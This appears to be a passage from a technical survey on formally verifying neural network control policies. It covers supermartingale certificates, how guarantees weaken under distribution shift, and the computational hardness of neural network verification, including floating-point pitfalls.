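A search for a certificate can fail because none exists, even if the system has the property. A proof rule is complete if every system with the property has a certificate that satisfies the rule. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows by example that rules demanding a strict decrease are not complete. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. With probability 1 the gambler eventually falls into debt, but the expected number of tosses is infinite. A function V with a strict decrease of ε would limit that expected number to V/ε, so no such function exists, although the property is true.

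The new rules break an omega-regular property into simpler claims: that the run eventually enters certain regions, that it never leaves them, and that the system as a whole stays safe with high enough probability. If the system has countably many states, every such property that holds with probability 1 has a certificate. For a property that holds with lower probability, certificates can prove bounds as close to the true probability as desired.

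An example from Abate, Giacobbe and Roy shows how a bound can approach the true value without reaching it. A random walk starts at 10 and moves up by 1 with probability 0.51 or down by 1 with probability 0.49. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is about 0.670. One way to certify a lower bound is to choose a high level and treat every run that reaches it before 0 as never reaching 0. Level 50 gives a bound of 0.62 and level 100 gives 0.664, but any finite level excludes some runs that would have returned to 0.

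These results show that certificates exist but don't explain how to find them. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives an automatic search for the full class of omega-regular properties, but only for systems and controllers that polynomial inequalities can describe, which excludes a typical neural network policy. The completeness result also doesn't yet extend to continuous states such as a robot's position and speed. Even where a certificate is guaranteed to exist, a network of the chosen size may be unable to represent it.

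### A function is not yet a proof

Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, warns against confusing a certificate with the random process that the proof is about. The certificate is a fixed function on states, while the process consists of the values that function takes along a run. One function can give rise to many supermartingales, depending on how one stops, shifts or time-compensates the process.

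The proof of the reach-avoid bound above used two such processes. The first bounds the risk and stops when the run reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). The second bounds the number of steps by adding ε to V for every step taken so far, which compensates for the expected decrease.

Suppose that, instead of ending the run after a successful crossing, someone carries the robot back to the first cell each time. The function W then jumps from 0 to 0.0641125, so its values along the continuing run no longer form a supermartingale. The certificate remains valid for each crossing, but it doesn't prove that the robot will stay upright forever with probability 0.9359. The robot completes 100 crossings without a fall only about 0.2% of the time.

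The definition of Žikelić and colleagues also requires a decrease where V equals 1/(1 − p). Their proof doesn't need this, because the process has already stopped there. The extra requirement can't make a false certificate pass, but it would reject the robot's certificate at its best bound, because the fallen state has this value and V never decreases from there.

If the owner cares about what happens after the system reaches its target, the specification has to include it. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gives a rule for systems that must avoid danger, reach a target and then stay there, and applies it to a pendulum controlled by a neural network. For the robot that makes repeated deliveries, the specification would need to cover a whole working day, and the certificate would have to depend on how many deliveries remain.

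## What each guarantee says after the environment changes

A certificate for a whole working day of deliveries relies on the floor behaving the same in the afternoon as in the morning. Every guarantee so far relies on an assumption of this kind, but the assumptions differ, so a change that invalidates one guarantee may leave another intact. "Distribution shift" is the usual term for any difference between the conditions in which a guarantee was obtained and those in which the policy runs. It covers at least five kinds of change.

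### Five kinds of change

- The frequency of states changes. The corridor robot may start half its runs in the second cell, while each action still has the same effect in each cell.
- The transition probabilities change. Someone mops the floor, and a fast step now ends in a fall with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05.
- The observations change. A faulty sensor reports the second cell when the robot is in the first. The floor is the same, but the robot now goes fast in both cells, and its chance of arriving drops from 0.938 to 0.9025.
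- The specification changes. The owner now wants the robot to arrive within three steps, which the policy achieves with probability 0.901.
- The policy changes, because somebody has trained it further.

The table shows what remains of each guarantee when only one of these things changes. A guarantee marked "lost" no longer supports any conclusion about the policy, though the policy may still perform as well as before.

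| Guarantee | Frequency of states | Transition probabilities | Observations | Specification | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret or PAC bound | Weaker by a bounded factor | Lost for the old policy | Lost for the old policy | Lost for the old policy | Holds for the algorithm's own updates |
| Policy certificate | New bound from the same data | Lost | Lost | Wider bound from the same data | New certificate each episode |
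| Statistical bound on a fixed policy | Weaker by a bounded factor | Lost | Lost | New bound from the same runs | Lost |
| Model checking | Holds for each state in the chain | Needs a new check | Needs a new check | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |
| Proof about single decisions | Holds | Holds, but may not ensure safety | Holds for readings in the region | Needs a new proof | Needs a new proof |
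| Closed-loop proof or certificate function | Holds within the initial set | Holds within the modelled range | Holds within the modelled error | Holds if the new property follows from the old | Needs a new check |

When only the frequency of states changes, proofs hold up better than averages. A proof that the robot never selects "forward" in some region does not depend on how often the robot is there. A closed-loop proof also still holds if every new starting state lies in its initial set. A model checker has already computed the probability of success from each state, so a new mix of starting states only changes how those probabilities are weighted. If the robot starts half its runs in each cell, it arrives with probability 0.944.

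A statistical bound applies to one mix of starting states, but it weakens predictably when that mix changes. If no starting state becomes more than five times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow at most fivefold, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The same argument works for optimality gaps, because they are never negative. It fails for a starting state that never occurred in the tests, since no finite factor limits the increase in that state's probability. ORLC keeps bounds for every state and can issue a certificate for a new starting state from the data it already has. In the simulation by Dann and colleagues, the certificates also tracked a sudden change in contexts.

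A change in the transition probabilities does more damage. A proof about single decisions doesn't involve them, so it remains true, but it may no longer keep anyone safe. If the robot never goes forward within 20 cm of a wall, that is little help on ice, where it needs a metre to stop. A closed-loop proof covers only the dynamics in its model. As for regret and PAC bounds, the theorem may well include the mopped floor among its environments, but it promises a good policy only to someone who trains again there. (If the floor changes while the robot is still learning, the relevant standard is dynamic regret.)

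A faulty sensor affects the closed loop in the same way as a different policy, because it changes the action the robot takes in a given state. The proof about single decisions still holds for every reading in the region it covers, but those readings may no longer mean that there is an obstacle ahead.

A new specification takes the least work to check if the original model or data was kept. A model checker can run the new query on the same chain, and testers can recheck their recorded runs, provided they did not choose the new specification because those runs satisfied it. A learner's counts also remain valid, but the old policy may be far from optimal under the new reward. ORLC's narrow intervals don't cover such a policy, so the new bound has to use the wider intervals that work for any policy.

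After a policy update, the old certificate function may still satisfy its conditions, so it is worth checking before searching for a new one.

### How far a value can move

The entries marked "Lost" apply when the size of the change is unknown. If its size has a known limit, part of the guarantee remains, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, without discounting. Let V(x) be the policy's expected return from state x in the old environment and Ṽ(x) its expected return in the new one. Under the policy, the old and new probabilities of moving from x to y are P(y|x) and P̃(y|x). Each value is the average of the values one step later:

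*V(x) = Σ P(y|x)V(y) and Ṽ(x) = Σ P̃(y|x)Ṽ(y),*

where the sums run over all next states y. Now subtract the second equation from the first, and add and subtract Σ P̃(y|x)V(y), which is the value of taking one step in the new environment and all later steps in the old one:

*V(x) − Ṽ(x) = Σ (P(y|x) − P̃(y|x))V(y) + Σ P̃(y|x)(V(y) − Ṽ(y)).*

The first sum is the loss from taking a single step in the new environment. Call it e(x). The second sum is the original difference one step later, averaged over the new environment. Replacing that difference by the same formula again and again leaves only one-step losses:

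*V(start) − Ṽ(start) = Σ N(x)e(x),*

where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x in the new environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) unrolls the discounted version in the same way.

For the robot on the mopped floor, the first cell is unchanged, so the one-step loss there is 0. In the second cell, the chance of reaching the goal falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a loss of 0.10. The robot reaches that cell with probability 0.9875 and takes one step there, so the total loss is 0.9875 × 0.10 = 0.09875, and the chance of arriving drops from 0.938 to 0.839. This is the exact change, not a bound. A robot that always goes slow loses nothing, so the optimality gap of the slow-then-fast policy grows from 0.037 to 0.136.

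The formula also covers faulty sensors and policy updates, because both change the probabilities of moving between states. When the sensor misreports the first cell, the one-step loss in that cell is 0.938 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.036, and the robot takes exactly one step there.

Usually the owner knows only a limit on the change. Let d be the most that the probability of any set of next states can change, whatever the current state. Returns in the example lie between 0 and 1, so no one-step loss exceeds d, and the total loss is at most d times the expected number of steps. For the robot this gives 0.10 × 2.2375, or about 0.22, more than twice the true loss. The bound is larger because it includes a loss of d for every step, although only the second cell changed.

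The bound is tighter when it accounts for which states the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) weights the change in each state by how often the policy visits that state in the learned model, so a large change in a rarely visited state adds little to the bound.

Bounds of this type are known as simulation lemmas. In the classic version, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and the value can move by at most γd/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with

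*γd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd))*

and prove that no smaller bound holds in general. (Both bounds have an extra term if the rewards also change.) With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and the two bounds are:

| Change per step (d) | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The classic argument adds d at every step to its bound on the difference between the old and new state distributions, so it can count the same probability more than once. With d = 0.01, the bound allows the two distributions to differ completely after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the part that the distributions share. At least 99% of that part remains shared after each step, so after 100 steps the shared part is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

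In the worst case, the policy stays in a good state forever in the old environment, but in the new one it enters a worthless state with probability d at each step and never leaves. Any environment with such an irreversible loss can come close to the bound, so a long-running system needs a very small d.

By the same reasoning, a small change in the environment can greatly weaken a statistical bound. Suppose 3,000 runs of 100 steps each, all without a failure, have established a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If transition probabilities can then shift by d = 0.001, the bound rises to 0.1% + (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), or about 9.6%. The true failure rate may have hardly changed, but we can't tell from the test data.

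An optimality gap can grow by twice the largest change in any policy's value, since the learned policy's return can fall while the best achievable return rises. Lobel and Parr use this argument to bound the loss from training in an inaccurate model. For example, if every policy's value can change by at most 0.05, a certified bound of 0.04 on the gap rises to 0.14.

### Why some restriction is necessary

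No nontrivial guarantee about outcomes holds after the environment changes unless something limits the change. Without a limit, the new environment may be one where every action in every starting state leads straight to a fall. Every policy then succeeds with probability 0, so the only lower bound on success that holds in all environments is 0. This is true regardless of how the policy was trained, how many tests it passed or how strong the original proof was.

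Statements about the network alone, such as "for these readings, the output is never 'forward'", still hold after the environment changes, but they do not cover the outcomes of the network's actions. Detecting the change and adapting to it is not a general solution either, because the first action after the change may lead to a state from which recovery is impossible.

Besides a limit on size, the restriction can be a range of possible environments, a learned description of how the inputs vary, or a boundary around the place where the change happened. Marzari and colleagues raise the open question of whether guarantees for systems in changing conditions should apply to the policy, to the closed loop or to a whole set of environments, and how to obtain them with a reasonable amount of computation.

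### Proving the property for a set of models

Suppose the robot's owner knows only that a fast step leads to a fall with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The model is then an interval MDP, and the slow-then-fast policy arrives with probability at least 0.839 on every floor in that range, so mopping no longer invalidates the guarantee. But the guarantee is also only 0.839 on a dry floor. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is 0.

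Interval models can give needlessly pessimistic guarantees when one cause affects many transitions. If a drone flies in wind of unknown direction, an interval model allows the wind to blow towards every obstacle at once. A parametric MDP avoids this by making the transition probabilities depend on shared parameters, here the wind's strength and direction.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify policies when nobody knows the parameters, their distribution or the resulting transition probabilities. The testers can only sample environments, for instance by flying the drone on different days, and record runs in each one. The method sets some environments aside for verification and proceeds as follows:

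1. For each of these environments, use the recorded runs to compute a range for every transition probability.
2. Find the policy's worst performance within those ranges.
3. Take the lowest result over all the environments as the guaranteed performance.
4. Bound the probability that a new environment gives a lower performance.

The drone experiment used 300 verification environments, with up to a million simulated flights in each. The policy's true probability of reaching the target without a crash was at least 0.711 in every sampled environment, and the method certified a lower bound of 0.710. With 99% confidence, the chance that this probability is below 0.710 in a new environment is at most 2.7%. In a check on 1,000 new environments, it was below 0.710 in 0.3% of them. If the testers had known the 300 success probabilities exactly, the 2.7% bound would have been about 1.5%, so having to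 estimate them added only about 1.2 percentage points.

The user can also ignore the worst few environments to get a higher guaranteed performance, but ignoring ten raises the bound on the risk to 7.5%.

This guarantee covers a change in the wind from one day to the next if both days come from the same distribution, but not a move to a windier region. The multi-task bound by Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues has the same limit.

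*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives proofs that hold for every parameter value in a region, however rare, without assuming a distribution over those values. The proofs also work for continuous states. The method treats the parameter as an extra part of the state that never changes during a run. A certificate function assigns a number to each combination of state and parameter value, and the usual conditions must hold for all combinations.

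Their running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90. At each step the controller adds up to 0.6 to the position, the environment adds an unknown constant u, and noise adds between −0.75 and 0.25. Their tool proves that, for every u between 0.25 and 0.5, always adding 0.6 gets the walk to the target with probability at least 0.9. This case is easy because even with the smallest u and the worst noise, the position rises by 0.1 at every step, so the walk is certain to reach 90.

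A harder task is to divide a whole range of parameters into values for which the specification holds and values for which the opposite guarantee holds. Using the better of two solvers, the tool reduced the undecided share to 15% within 15 minutes in all three versions of the walk, but reached 12.5% in only two.

This method has three restrictions for the owner of a neural network policy. Its automatic search, like the search by Henzinger and colleagues, handles only polynomial systems and controllers. The parameter must stay constant during a run, so a proof for each fixed wind speed doesn't cover wind that picks up halfway. The controller may also depend on the parameter, and proving that each wind speed has a suitable controller is weaker than proving that one controller works for all of them. The constant action of 0.6 happens to give the stronger result.

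### Learning a model of the shift

Sometimes nobody can write down the set of possible changes. It is easy to write a formula for "every laser reading within 2 cm of the nominal one", but hard to write one for "the same street sign with more snow on it".

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the formula with a generative model, a network trained on examples of the change. The model takes an original image and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered image. Different values of z give different versions of the change, such as more or less fog. The researchers join this network to the classifier and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier's answer is correct for every z within a given distance of a typical value.

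Image generators often end in a smooth S-shaped function, but many verifiers were built for ReLU networks. A verifier can enclose the curve between straight lines, but it may then find a counterexample that the real network could never produce. When that happens, the method of Wu and colleagues tightens the lines around that point and repeats the verification, which keeps the problem smaller than tightening them everywhere.

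VNN-COMP uses a benchmark of this kind in which a generator shears handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, slanting them sideways, and a classifier has to recognise them. In the 2026 results by Ladner and colleagues, six tools solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding a counterexample in 8. Seven of ACT's ten incorrect results came from this benchmark.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark applies the idea to a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier handles four inputs instead of all the pixels. The tools must check whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

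These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so a generator trained on slanted digits provides no evidence about blurred ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They cite theoretical results showing that, under favourable conditions, a trained generator can produce images close to nearly every real altered image. But a classifier may still give different answers for two very similar images, so covering the real images would also require a proof that the answer stays correct in a small neighbourhood of each generated image.

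A failed proof can still be useful because a person can look at the counterexample. The classifier is at fault if the counterexample is a recognisable digit, but if it is an implausible smudge, the generator probably needs more training data in that area.

### Reclaiming part of an old proof

Often only part of the environment changes, as when something spills in one room of a warehouse. *VeRecycle* shows how to keep part of an old certificate when the dynamics have changed in a known region, without any information about the new dynamics there.

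Let C be a reach-avoid certificate that proves success with probability at least ρ, and let m be the lowest value of C in the changed region (more precisely, its infimum). If m is at least 1, the same certificate still proves success with probability at least

*min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).*

The chance that C ever reaches m is at most 1/m, by the supermartingale argument in the previous section. Entering the changed region requires C to reach m, so the bound holds even if we count every entry as a failure, whatever happens inside the region.

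In the paper's example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a certified success probability of 0.88. Water then spills in another room, and the reclaimed guarantee is 0.70, which corresponds to a minimum value of about 3.3 for the certificate C in the wet room. The method can use a lower bound on C from bound propagation instead of the exact minimum, which makes the guarantee slightly lower but keeps it sound.

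The formula gives the best guarantee that the old certificate can provide against every possible change in the region. The robot might get stuck there, for example, in which case C does not decrease at all. A new certificate might prove more, but training and verifying one from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, while *VeRecycle* was three orders of magnitude faster. With the best original certificates, *VeRecycle* also gave stronger guarantees, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.53 from scratch. Some other certificates had unnecessarily low values in rooms the robot hardly needed. In those cases, improving the old certificate gave better guarantees than the formula but took longer.

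The method works best when another route exists. For a longer journey across nine rooms, the paper uses a separate policy and certificate for each move between neighbouring rooms. After the spill, the guarantee for the original route dropped to zero. A search over the reclaimed certificates found another route with a guarantee of at least 0.33, without retraining any policy.

If the second cell of the corridor has changed in some unknown way, the certificate's lowest value in the changed region is about 0.8. Because this is less than 1, nothing is reclaimable. This is correct, since the robot has no other route and might now get stuck in that cell every time. To recover the figure of 0.839, the owner has to know how slippery the cell has become.

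The guarantee of 0.70 also depends on drawing the boundary correctly. It no longer applies if some of the water has run under a door into the next room and nobody has noticed.

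## How hard verification is for neural networks

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on a neural network verifier, which may run out of time, as whiRL did with the Aurora policy. Faster processors and better software have helped a great deal, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that these timeouts will ever disappear.

### What NP-completeness means

The basic verification problem is to decide whether some input in a region makes the network's output violate the specification. This problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network on it.

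Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A method that always solved it in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which decades of research have found no such method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

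The owner of a policy usually hopes that no input violates the specification, but there is no obvious short proof of this. Deciding whether every input satisfies the specification is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, then no proof system has short proofs for all safe networks.

### A logic puzzle in one hidden layer

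Translating one NP-complete problem into a question about a network is enough to prove that verification is hard. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three variables or negated variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices.

The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not b" becomes 1 − b, and the whole clause becomes a single neuron:

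*ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c).*

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, the only assignment that makes the clause false. It outputs 0 for the other seven assignments.

Fractions spoil the translation. If every input is 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause neuron outputs 0 and every formula seems to have a solution. The network therefore adds a penalty for each input x:

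*x − ReLU(2x − 1).*

When x is at most 1/2, the ReLU is 0 and the penalty is x. When x is above 1/2, the penalty is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The penalty is therefore the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

Let the output y be the sum of all the penalties and clause neurons. No term is negative, so y = 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y ≤ 0. A verifier that can either prove that y is always positive or find a counterexample can therefore solve 3-SAT.

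The network is also small. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs n + m + 1 neurons in one hidden layer. The extra neuron adds up the inputs, and the ReLU leaves their sum unchanged because it is never negative. For 200 variables and 850 clauses, that makes 1,051 neurons.

### Correcting the original proof

Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in *Reluplex* in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof but saw no reason to doubt the result.

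The proof of hardness also used 3-SAT and needed to exclude fractions. An input x passed its test if ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) was between 0 and a small tolerance ε. But every x between 0 and 1 passes, including fractions such as x = 1/2, where both terms are zero. Katz and colleagues corrected the hardness proof in an extended version of their paper.

NP-completeness also requires showing that the problem belongs to NP. A counterexample can serve as evidence for this only if its number of digits is polynomial in the size of the problem, and the 2017 proof did not bound that number. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are active. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a counterexample with those active neurons exists. The longer version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and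 Lange, 2022), shows that standard facts about linear programs also provide the missing bound on the digits.

Verification is hard even for very simple networks. The encoding above is a close variant of one by Sälzer and Lange, who also prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves worst-case hardness for networks with one hidden layer on any input region that contains an open set, however small. The proof starts from networks without biases, which behave the same at every scale, so a shifted copy fits into any such region.

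### Deep networks with four neurons per layer

The encoding uses one input per variable, but verification can be hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and widths two and three are still open for arbitrary inputs. Splitting the input region nevertheless works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

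The single input encodes a list of truth values in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. With 50 variables, two valid inputs can differ by as little as 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. A verifier that repeatedly halves the interval may need about 2⁵⁰ pieces to separate all the valid inputs.

### Networks that run on their own output

A closed loop applies the same map repeatedly, which can make verification much harder. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer, in which each output becomes the next input. They ask whether any state in a starting box reaches a target box within T steps. If the target box contains all the unsafe states, "no" means the system is safe for T steps from every state in the starting box.

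| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written in unary | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

Writing a million in unary takes a million strokes, so the size of the input grows with the number of steps. In binary it takes only 20 digits, so a short input can specify an enormous number of steps. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

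For any computer program, the proof constructs a network that carries out the program when applied repeatedly. The program is written as a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape of zeros and ones. The network works on four numbers. The first stores the tape to the left of the head, the second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, the third is scratch space, and the fourth is a warning flag.

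Storing a tape in one number takes care, because a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so no continuous function can read off the first digit. Bournez and colleagues therefore use base 4, writing each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or about 0.484. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that start with 3 between 0.75 and 1, so a continuous function can distinguish them by rising from 0 to 1 in the gap. To move the head, the network multiplies one tape by 4 and removes its first digit, then divides the other by 4 and puts a new digit in front.

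Most points in the starting box contain the digit 0 or 2 and encode no tape, and no useful continuous function can convert them all into valid codes. Instead, the network checks each digit before reading it and sets the flag to a nonzero value if the digit is invalid. The flag then stays nonzero, and the target box requires it to be zero, so an invalid starting point cannot cause a false alarm. This extends the exact simulation from a scattered set of codes to the full boxes that verifiers work with.

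For closed loops, as the last row of the table shows, deciding whether a loop stays safe forever can be as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts. Certificate functions can prove safety for runs of any length, but for any sound form of certificate that a computer can check, some safe loops have none. If every safe loop had one, a computer could decide whether a loop with a single starting state is safe by alternating between simulating another step and checking another candidate certificate. Eventually, either the simulation would reach an unsafe state or a candidate would pass, so this procedure would decide an undecidable problem. The completeness theorem of Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a computer can check it.

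This matters less for a well-designed controller. Engineers want controllers to damp disturbances, but here each move of the head multiplies one of the stored numbers by 4, so an error in that number can grow a trillionfold in 20 moves. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder cases disappear for maps that never increase distances, but they have not proved it. Their theorem also doesn't show that trained networks behave like the constructed ones. Real computers store only finitely many digits, so a loop with four 64-bit numbers has at most 2²⁵⁶ states. An algorithm could therefore answer the question in principle, but it would take far too long to run.

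### Counting, uncertain weights and transformers

An owner may want to know what proportion of inputs lead to an unsafe action, not just whether any do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP. In the 3-SAT network, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input with y = 0, so counting those inputs means counting the solutions. An exact count also answers the yes-or-no question, so counting is at least as hard, and most theorists think it is much harder.

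Approximate counts are more practical than exact ones. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) computes approximate counts with provable error bounds. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the counting problem for learned policies and points to an approximation algorithm with a probabilistic guarantee.

Random sampling is enough if an error of 0.1% is acceptable, but it can't distinguish a tiny proportion from zero. A formula with 50 variables may have only one solution among about 10¹⁵ possible assignments. At a million random tries per second, finding it would take about 36 years on average.

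Uncertainty about the weights makes even the simplest networks hard to verify. A network without activation functions is linear, so linear programming can verify it in polynomial time. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete when some weights are known only to within a tolerance, however small. It is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, because multiplying an uncertain weight by an unknown input gives a product of two unknowns.

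Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, raise a further difficulty because their input can have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder give a specified answer. The problem is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them. It becomes decidable when numbers have fixed precision, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard (NEXPTIME is also called NEXP). The vision transformers in VNN-COMP avoid this difficulty because they take images of a fixed size.

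### What fast bounds cannot do

Bound propagation runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, it must fail to prove some true properties. In the 3-SAT network, for example, plain interval propagation bounds x and ReLU(2x − 1) separately, each between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1) between −1 and 1. For n variables, the resulting lower bound on y is −n, although y is never negative.

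Straight-line bounds are tighter, but still not tight enough. The line above ReLU(2x − 1) on this region is x, so the lower bound on the penalty is x − x = 0 for every x. The penalty was the only term that excluded fractions, so the relaxation now allows them. With every input at 1/2, the clause neurons can also be 0, so the lower bound on y is 0 for every formula, whether or not it has a solution.

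Choosing better lines would not help, because for a single ReLU, this upper line and the two lower limits, 0 and the neuron's input, already form the tightest possible convex region. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites work by Salman and colleagues that unifies most relaxation methods in one convex framework and suggests an inherent barrier to how tight layer-by-layer methods can be. To get past it, a verifier has to consider several neurons jointly or split the region. Splitting every input at 1/2 makes all the penalties exact but can produce 2ⁿ parts for n inputs.

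Verification also remains hard when an approximate answer is enough. Bournez and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks of width 4, computing the lowest output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard.

### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, are now a routine test despite their enormous number of mode combinations.

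The difficulty of verification depends more on how many neurons can switch mode within the region than on the total number of neurons. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, and neurons that can't switch are effectively linear. If only ten neurons in a network of a million can switch, verification requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs.

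Training can aim to make networks easier to verify. Jia and Rinard trained small image classifiers with a method by Xiao and colleagues that encourages neurons to stay in one mode near each training image. An exact verifier could then prove robustness for 94.6% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For colour photographs and changes of up to 2/255, the figure was 44.7%. Training on sets of states, as in the navigation task from ARCH-COMP, can also make verification much faster. But these methods have to be part of training, so they can't make an existing policy easier to verify, only a newly trained replacement.

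One might also hope that networks that are hard to verify are rare cases that depend on exact weights. The simplex method for linear programs is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but slight random changes to the numbers make it fast on average, which helps explain why it works so well in practice.

The same hope fails for exact verification. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates a formula with m clauses into a network whose highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all clauses can be true at once from those in which at most 90% can. For these two kinds of formula, the highest output is m/3 and at most 0.3m respectively. The difference grows with the size of the network, so random noise of about 0.0005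 on every weight rarely changes the right answer. The probability that it does is at most about 0.03% for a formula with 64 clauses, and smaller for longer formulas. An exact verifier that was fast on average for all such noisy networks would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which few researchers think possible. Soltanalian adds that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

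Some networks that look hard to verify have very short proofs. Suppose a formula with 1,000 variables contains eight clauses on a, b and c, one for each combination of plain and negated variables. Every assignment of true or false to a, b and c violates exactly one of these clauses, so the formula has no solution. To prove this for the network, it is enough to split a, b and c at 1/2, which gives eight cases instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ from splitting every variable. In each case, one clause neuron and the three penalties add up to at least 1, and no other term is negative, so y is at least 1.

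The verifier still has to find the right three inputs among the thousand, and another formula of the same size may have no short proof. No known quick test always distinguishes formulas that have short proofs from those that don't. When a verifier times out, the policy may be unsafe, the shortest proof may be impractically long, or the verifier may have split on the wrong neurons. It therefore makes sense to try verification early in development, while developers can still change the network.

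### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. With 64-bit numbers it gives 1. The order matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even with 32-bit numbers. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

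Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point error can invalidate claims about ordinary trained networks. They darkened images to the point where MIPVerify, an exact verifier, would only just report that no permitted change could alter the classification. They then used the verifier to find the most dangerous permitted change and made tiny random adjustments to the resulting image. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a misclassified image inside the supposedly safe region. A fast but less accurate way of computing convolutions failed for half of the images.

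CROWN, a looser verifier, gave some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. However, Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN did produce false proofs.

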